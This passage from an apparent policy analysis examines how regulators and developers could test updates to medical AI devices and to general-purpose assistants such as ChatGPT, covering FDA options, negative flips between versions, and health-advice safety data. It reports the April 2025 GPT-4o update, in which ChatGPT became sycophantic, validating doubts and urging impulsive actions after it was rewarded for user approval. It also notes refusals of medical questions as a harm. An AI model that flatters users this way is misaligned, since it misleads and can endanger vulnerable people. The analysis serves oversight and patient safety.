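The second stage would confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The methods range from stored patient cases and silent runs to prospective clinical studies, which the FDA might not require for every device. The law firm WSGR stresses that the FDA would assess the finished device, including its prompts and safeguards, not just the foundation model. A supplier's claim that its new model scores higher would therefore not justify an update on its own.

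When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. That makes sense for a new device but is a weak test for an update, because an update could be much worse than the previous version and still match a typical clinician.

The FDA has not decided which changes to these devices would need its authorisation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from internal records to authorisation before release, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one possibility for changes the maker can anticipate. A maker might also "re-benchmark" a modified device, meaning retest it on the capabilities it originally had to show.

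Whether re-benchmarking would protect patients depends on the pass mark. If the original limit was 10% dangerous answers on each question, the update would pass on all four questions in the table, including chest pain. To catch the negative flip, the maker would also have to compare the new version with the old one.

AI judges could score these tests if they were held to the same standard as human experts and were independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Independence would remove a conflict of interest, but an independent judge can still pass most unsafe answers.

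The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at set times and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Another question is whether supervisory AI agents could do part of this monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents.

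The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's foundation model. It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the supplier would confidentially tell the FDA about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to prove that their own devices were safe. The file could help a maker whose supplier cooperates, but it would not stop a supplier from changing its model without notice, and the FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose much.

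### How others responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around categories instead of risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency". This is good advice for updates, because a maker can compare two versions far more easily on a defined task than on general competence.

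The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to treating devices for patients as automatically riskier. It argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and the decision. That is fair for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, but a patient at home with chest pain often has nobody to check the answer.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points to a more basic gap, which is that the FDA discusses how to test these devices but not how makers should set the requirements that the pass marks are based on. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, also doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before authorisation in exchange for monitoring afterwards, because in her experience it has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to these companies, strongly favours the trade, arguing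 that early studies can bankrupt a company and cannot predict every failure. However, patients would bear the risk while the monitoring data accumulated.

Abou Mrad and colleagues, most of whom work at Johns Hopkins University, object that the FDA does not specify what evidence a maker needs for an update that an AI judge selected. Some legal experts question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

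After an FDA advisory meeting in late 2024, the American College of Radiology called for updated routes to market for generative AI, while AdvaMed, the device makers' association, considered the existing ones sufficient (Al-Faruque, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, 2025).

### What regulators plan next

Officials from the FDA and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said in a statement before her talk that the UK was "moving from policy into practice". She cited AI Airlock, the agency's sandbox for medical AI, and called for close collaboration with the FDA.

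The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The commission favours regulating products throughout their lives, which would suit devices that change often, but makers still need to know what test an update must pass.

The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. That year it also wants to finalise its broader guidance on AI devices, which has been in draft since January 2025, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). If the generative AI guidance takes as long to finalise, makers will not have final guidance on updating generative devices until 2028 or later.

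## What carries over to general-purpose assistants

General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are chatbots for any subject, offered without a specific medical intended use. Hundreds of millions of people ask them about their health, and the developers replace the underlying models every few months. Medical regulators do not generally review the new versions before release, although an update can make an assistant's advice about chest pain worse, just as it can with a medical device.

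### How many people ask, and what they use

More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, and over 40 million people send one each day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures all come from OpenAI. Many of the questions are about insurance or diet, but in a study of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, about one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions.

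Developers now also sell health features. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. Anthropic had introduced similar connections for paying US subscribers in January. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company first tried a separate health space, but more than 70% of its testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. A regulator that oversaw only the health space would have missed most of those conversations.

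### Why device law mostly leaves them alone

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their health products are not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. The US exclusion for clinical decision support would not cover these products, because it applies only to software for health professionals. The companies rely instead on their disclaimers and on the FDA's willingness to accept those disclaimers.

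So far the FDA seems willing to leave some software unregulated. In January 2026 Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said that software "simply providing information" needs no FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. The agency's August discussion paper on generative devices does not settle which programs count as devices, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

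*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center article by two students, argues that a disclaimer should not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can infer an intended use from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its customers, and OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. This argument is persuasive for a product that comments on a user's laboratory results, but less so for assistants in general, because the same reasoning might make a search engine a medical device.

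### Early evidence that updates make some answers worse

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The paper's first version tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4 had merely switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime".

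They were right about the model's ability, but patients depend on the answers they actually get. If the old version would have told a patient to go to hospital and the new one tells them to wait until morning, that patient is worse off, even if a differently worded prompt would have produced the right advice.

Some differences between versions are only random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a single version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

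Apple researchers studied negative flips in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024). They updated a base model and trained it for a particular task in the same way as before, but the new version still got some cases wrong that the old version had got right. They then added a compatibility adapter, a small module trained to preserve the old version's correct answers. It reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so most remained.

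The problem persists in later models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small, freely downloadable models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, yet on one set of programming problems each new version failed 17 to 40 problems that its predecessor had solved, which was at least 6% of the predecessor's successes. Randomness cannot explain these failures, because the researchers had switched it off.

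Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old version. Of three updates they describe in detail, this clearly helped only one, by 1.8 points. In the other two, using the old version avoided about as many errors as it introduced.

### Medical answers across successive versions

The largest set of real medical conversations comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less.

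| Share of conversations rated high-risk | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.2 are the least certain because one country had only 30 conversations with it. The rise up to GPT-5.1 remained when the researchers adjusted for country and type of question. Among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk share also rose, from 19.0% to 27.8%.

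This still does not prove that the updates made the advice worse. People may ask an assistant harder questions as they come to trust it. Longer conversations would also raise the figure by themselves, because a single high-risk reply makes the whole conversation count as high-risk. If every reply had a 5% chance of being high-risk, 14% of conversations with three replies would count as high-risk, compared with 26% of those with six. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. Since each version answered different questions, nobody can count flips from these data.

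OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the opposite trend for later models. Physicians who compared 3,500 responses found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in GPT-5.5 Instant's responses than in those from older models or those written by other physicians. In live use, the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months.

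Both findings could be true, since they cover different models and measure different things. A fall of 71% limits how much new harm there can be. If the monitor used to flag 100 responses in a sample of a given size, it now flags 29 in a sample of the same size, so at most 29 can be errors that the old version would have avoided. But OpenAI does not say how many of the 29 are new errors, or whether they mainly affect particular patients.

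An update can also change who gets the worse answers. *IatroBench* (2026) compares how much clinical content a model gives when the same question seems to come from a member of the public or from a physician. GPT-4o gave less to the public, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave less to physicians, mostly because these two models used up their permitted length before writing any answer. The check was small, and a higher length limit might have removed the effect.

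Warnings to see a doctor have become rare too. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the one model tested for 2022, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The drop is less alarming than it looks because the old warnings were often missing where a mistake could be dangerous. The 2022 model attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

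The quality of answers depends heavily on the patient's language, at least with weaker models. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), models that a clinic could run on its own computers gave harmful answers to 5% of questions in English and 38% in Hausa, a West African language. The one leading commercial model tested gave no harmful answers in either language. *HealMed* (2026) similarly found that proprietary models held up best in languages with less training data. Both studies tested models at a single point in time. No one appears to have published a count of negative flips on medical questions between versions of a major assistant, either overall or by language or patient group.

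### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to please its users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health.

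The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that limited sycophancy.

The combined version then did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good test and trial results, and it chose to release the version.

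The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards the company promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the change to be small.

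A plan like those the FDA authorises would not necessarily have stopped the release. Nobody had written a criterion for sycophancy, so the update would have met every existing criterion. The lesson for medical devices is that an update should have to pass the planned tests before release, but someone should still be able to stop it if it seems wrong even though it passes.

### What EU law requires when a model changes

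The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses them in medicine. Since August 2025, developers releasing new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and keep both up to date. In the EU, a medical device maker therefore has a right to information that the FDA would only invite suppliers to file voluntarily, but not to advance notice of every change. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so the developer revises the existing documentation after an ordinary update.

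Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider public health, but they largely decide for themselves whether wrong medical advice is a systemic risk. The Act does not require developers to count negative flips.

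### Intended use and criteria fixed in advance

A stated intended use doesn't carry over well to general-purpose assistants. It limits which patients and questions a medical device has to be tested on, but an assistant answers questions about almost anything. EU documentation must list the tasks a model is meant for, but "answering questions" would cover both a request for a recipe and a question about stroke symptoms.

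Developers could instead test each medical use they know to be common, and the data for this exist. Of the donated conversations about symptoms or existing conditions, 33% to 48% were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information, so a developer with limited time should start with symptoms.

Criteria fixed in advance carry over well to general-purpose assistants for a defined list of health problems. Developers already know the method, because the code of practice has them define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. OpenAI publishes health scores but no limit on how much worse an update may be at, say, recognising a heart attack. A developer could begin with emergencies such as crushing chest pain, since few doctors would dispute that it needs an ambulance, though they disagree about many other answers.

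### Sealed tests and outside checks

Keeping test data secret is harder for an assistant than for a scanner model. OpenAI published the conversations and scoring rules of its HealthBench test in 2025, which lets outsiders check its results but also lets any developer train on the test material, even by accident. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, and their feedback shapes both ChatGPT's answers and the criteria for judging them. A gap in that feedback could therefore affect both the model and the test. Frequent releases also make a test harder to keep secret, because each use reveals a little about it.

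An independent body could hold the sealed cases, but it would need access to the product that patients use. Researchers normally test models through an API, which other software uses to send them questions. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to two models three times each, both through the API and through ChatGPT. They recorded how often the answer invited the user to continue, for instance by asking for more details.

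| Answers inviting the user to continue | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 71% | 99% |
| Through ChatGPT | 98% | 67% |

A researcher with only the API would have reported a large rise from one model to the next, while people using ChatGPT would have seen a large fall. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-5.4 had web search and more time to reason. The medical content differed less between the API and ChatGPT. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. Any outside test of updates seems to need one.

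### Comparators and groups of patients

Comparing each update with two earlier versions is probably the easiest practice to adopt, because the developer has the old models and can run them on the same questions overnight. OpenAI already compares new models with recent ones, and reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench. Comparing only with the last version would allow bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive updates. But the first version is a poor second comparator for an assistant, because GPT-3.5 would be too easy to match. The best earlier result on each kind of question would be more useful.

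Results by patient group are more necessary for general-purpose assistants, and also harder to obtain. Suppose 0.1% of the 40 million people who ask health questions each day write in a particular language, and an update raises the rate of dangerous answers they get from 5% to 10%. They would get 2,000 more dangerous answers a day, but the overall rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points.

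Developers have little excuse for not reporting results by language, because they know the language of each question even though they usually do not know the user's race, income or illnesses. OpenAI works with physicians who together speak 49 languages, yet its June announcement gives only overall gains.

For other groups, the tests need invented or donated patient histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their judge score 5,657 conversations again with what each user had revealed in earlier chats. The judge now rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as high-risk, though its instructions also changed slightly between the two rounds, which may explain part of the increase. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine. A test made of single questions would miss such cases because it leaves out what the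 user said earlier.

Health features can also leave out a group of users. When Pu and colleagues tried ChatGPT's health mode, it did not switch on for eight of the 50 questions, all of them about someone else's health. In the donated data from Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. If OpenAI improved only the health mode, mothers asking about their children might gain less than other users.

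### Notices, old versions and rollback

Change notices work only partly for general-purpose assistants. A hospital can train its doctors on a new version, but someone who asks about a rash twice a year will not read release notes. OpenAI's promise to publish known limitations is more useful to researchers and companies that build on its models than to patients. For patients, the developer could add a short note to the answer itself when the assistant's advice on a serious matter has changed enough to justify the interruption.

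Software companies can often request an old version of a model by its release date, but consumers lose old versions quickly. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and by early August Pu and colleagues could no longer select it in ChatGPT. Keeping every version available to everyone would be expensive and not obviously safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days, but people may miss a version because it flattered them. Researchers have a stronger case for access, because they need the old version to find out what an update changed. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the internal numbers) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which at least keeps such comparisons possible.

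Rollback works better for assistants than for devices. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for everyone in a day, without any hospital having to install it. But a rollback also loses some correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer one's. A rollback after three days disturbs few people, but after a year a narrower repair may do less harm than a rollback.

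### Finding out about harm

Incident reporting depends on somebody recognising an incident. A doctor may notice that a device missed a tumour, but a person who follows bad advice at home may never learn that it was bad. The developer doesn't know what happened to the patient after the conversation, and the hospital that does know has no record of the advice. A lawsuit sometimes connects the two, as in a recent case Pu and colleagues mention, in which ChatGPT allegedly failed to recommend immediate care to a user with a blood clot in the lungs.

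Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models report a death within 10 days and serious harm to health within 15, much as medical device makers do. But those deadlines start only once the developer knows of the harm and the model's part in it. Developers could make reporting easier by adding a reporting button for users and doctors, and regulators could pay for regular donations of conversations like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected.

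A staged release can reveal more than reports can. If a developer gave a new version to one in 1,000 of the people who ask about health, about 40,000 people would use it within a day. Detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 2 to 8 per 10,000 takes about 22,000 conversations with each version. No hospital could collect that many so fast. However, AI judges would have to score most of the conversations, and they tend to pass unsafe answers.

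### Whether device rules would do more harm than good

The main argument against applying device rules to assistants is that delay also harms patients. Suppose 40 million people each ask one health question a day, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and an update would halve that rate. Each day of delay would then result in 20,000 dangerous answers that the update would have prevented. Over 90 days, the FDA's usual target for a 510(k) review, the total would be 1.8 million.

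Supporters of light regulation add that assistants give people medical knowledge they would otherwise have to pay or wait for. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites an estimate that wide adoption of AI could save 5% to 10% of US healthcare spending. These are reasons to allow assistants, but they have little bearing on how to test updates. Someone with no doctor is still worse off if an update misses a problem that the previous version would have caught.

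Strict rules could also lead developers to make their assistants refuse medical questions. A refusal can be as harmful as a wrong answer, so any test would have to count missing advice as an error, as *IatroBench* does.

Delay is a strong argument against a 90-day review of every update, but a much weaker one against the practices that carry over best. Testing the old and new versions on the same sealed questions, with results reported by language and a limit on how much worse the new version may do in emergencies, might take a week. In the example, a week's delay would lead to 140,000 more dangerous answers if the update was good. If the update would instead have doubled the rate of dangerous answers, the week of testing would prevent 280,000 of them, plus 40,000 for each further day that the fault would have gone unnoticed.

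How much testing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often updates are harmful, which outsiders cannot know while developers publish only averages. It also depends on what an update is for. A version that recognises more heart attacks should not be delayed for long. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was largely meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and few patients would have suffered if OpenAI had spent another week finding out why its testers were uneasy.
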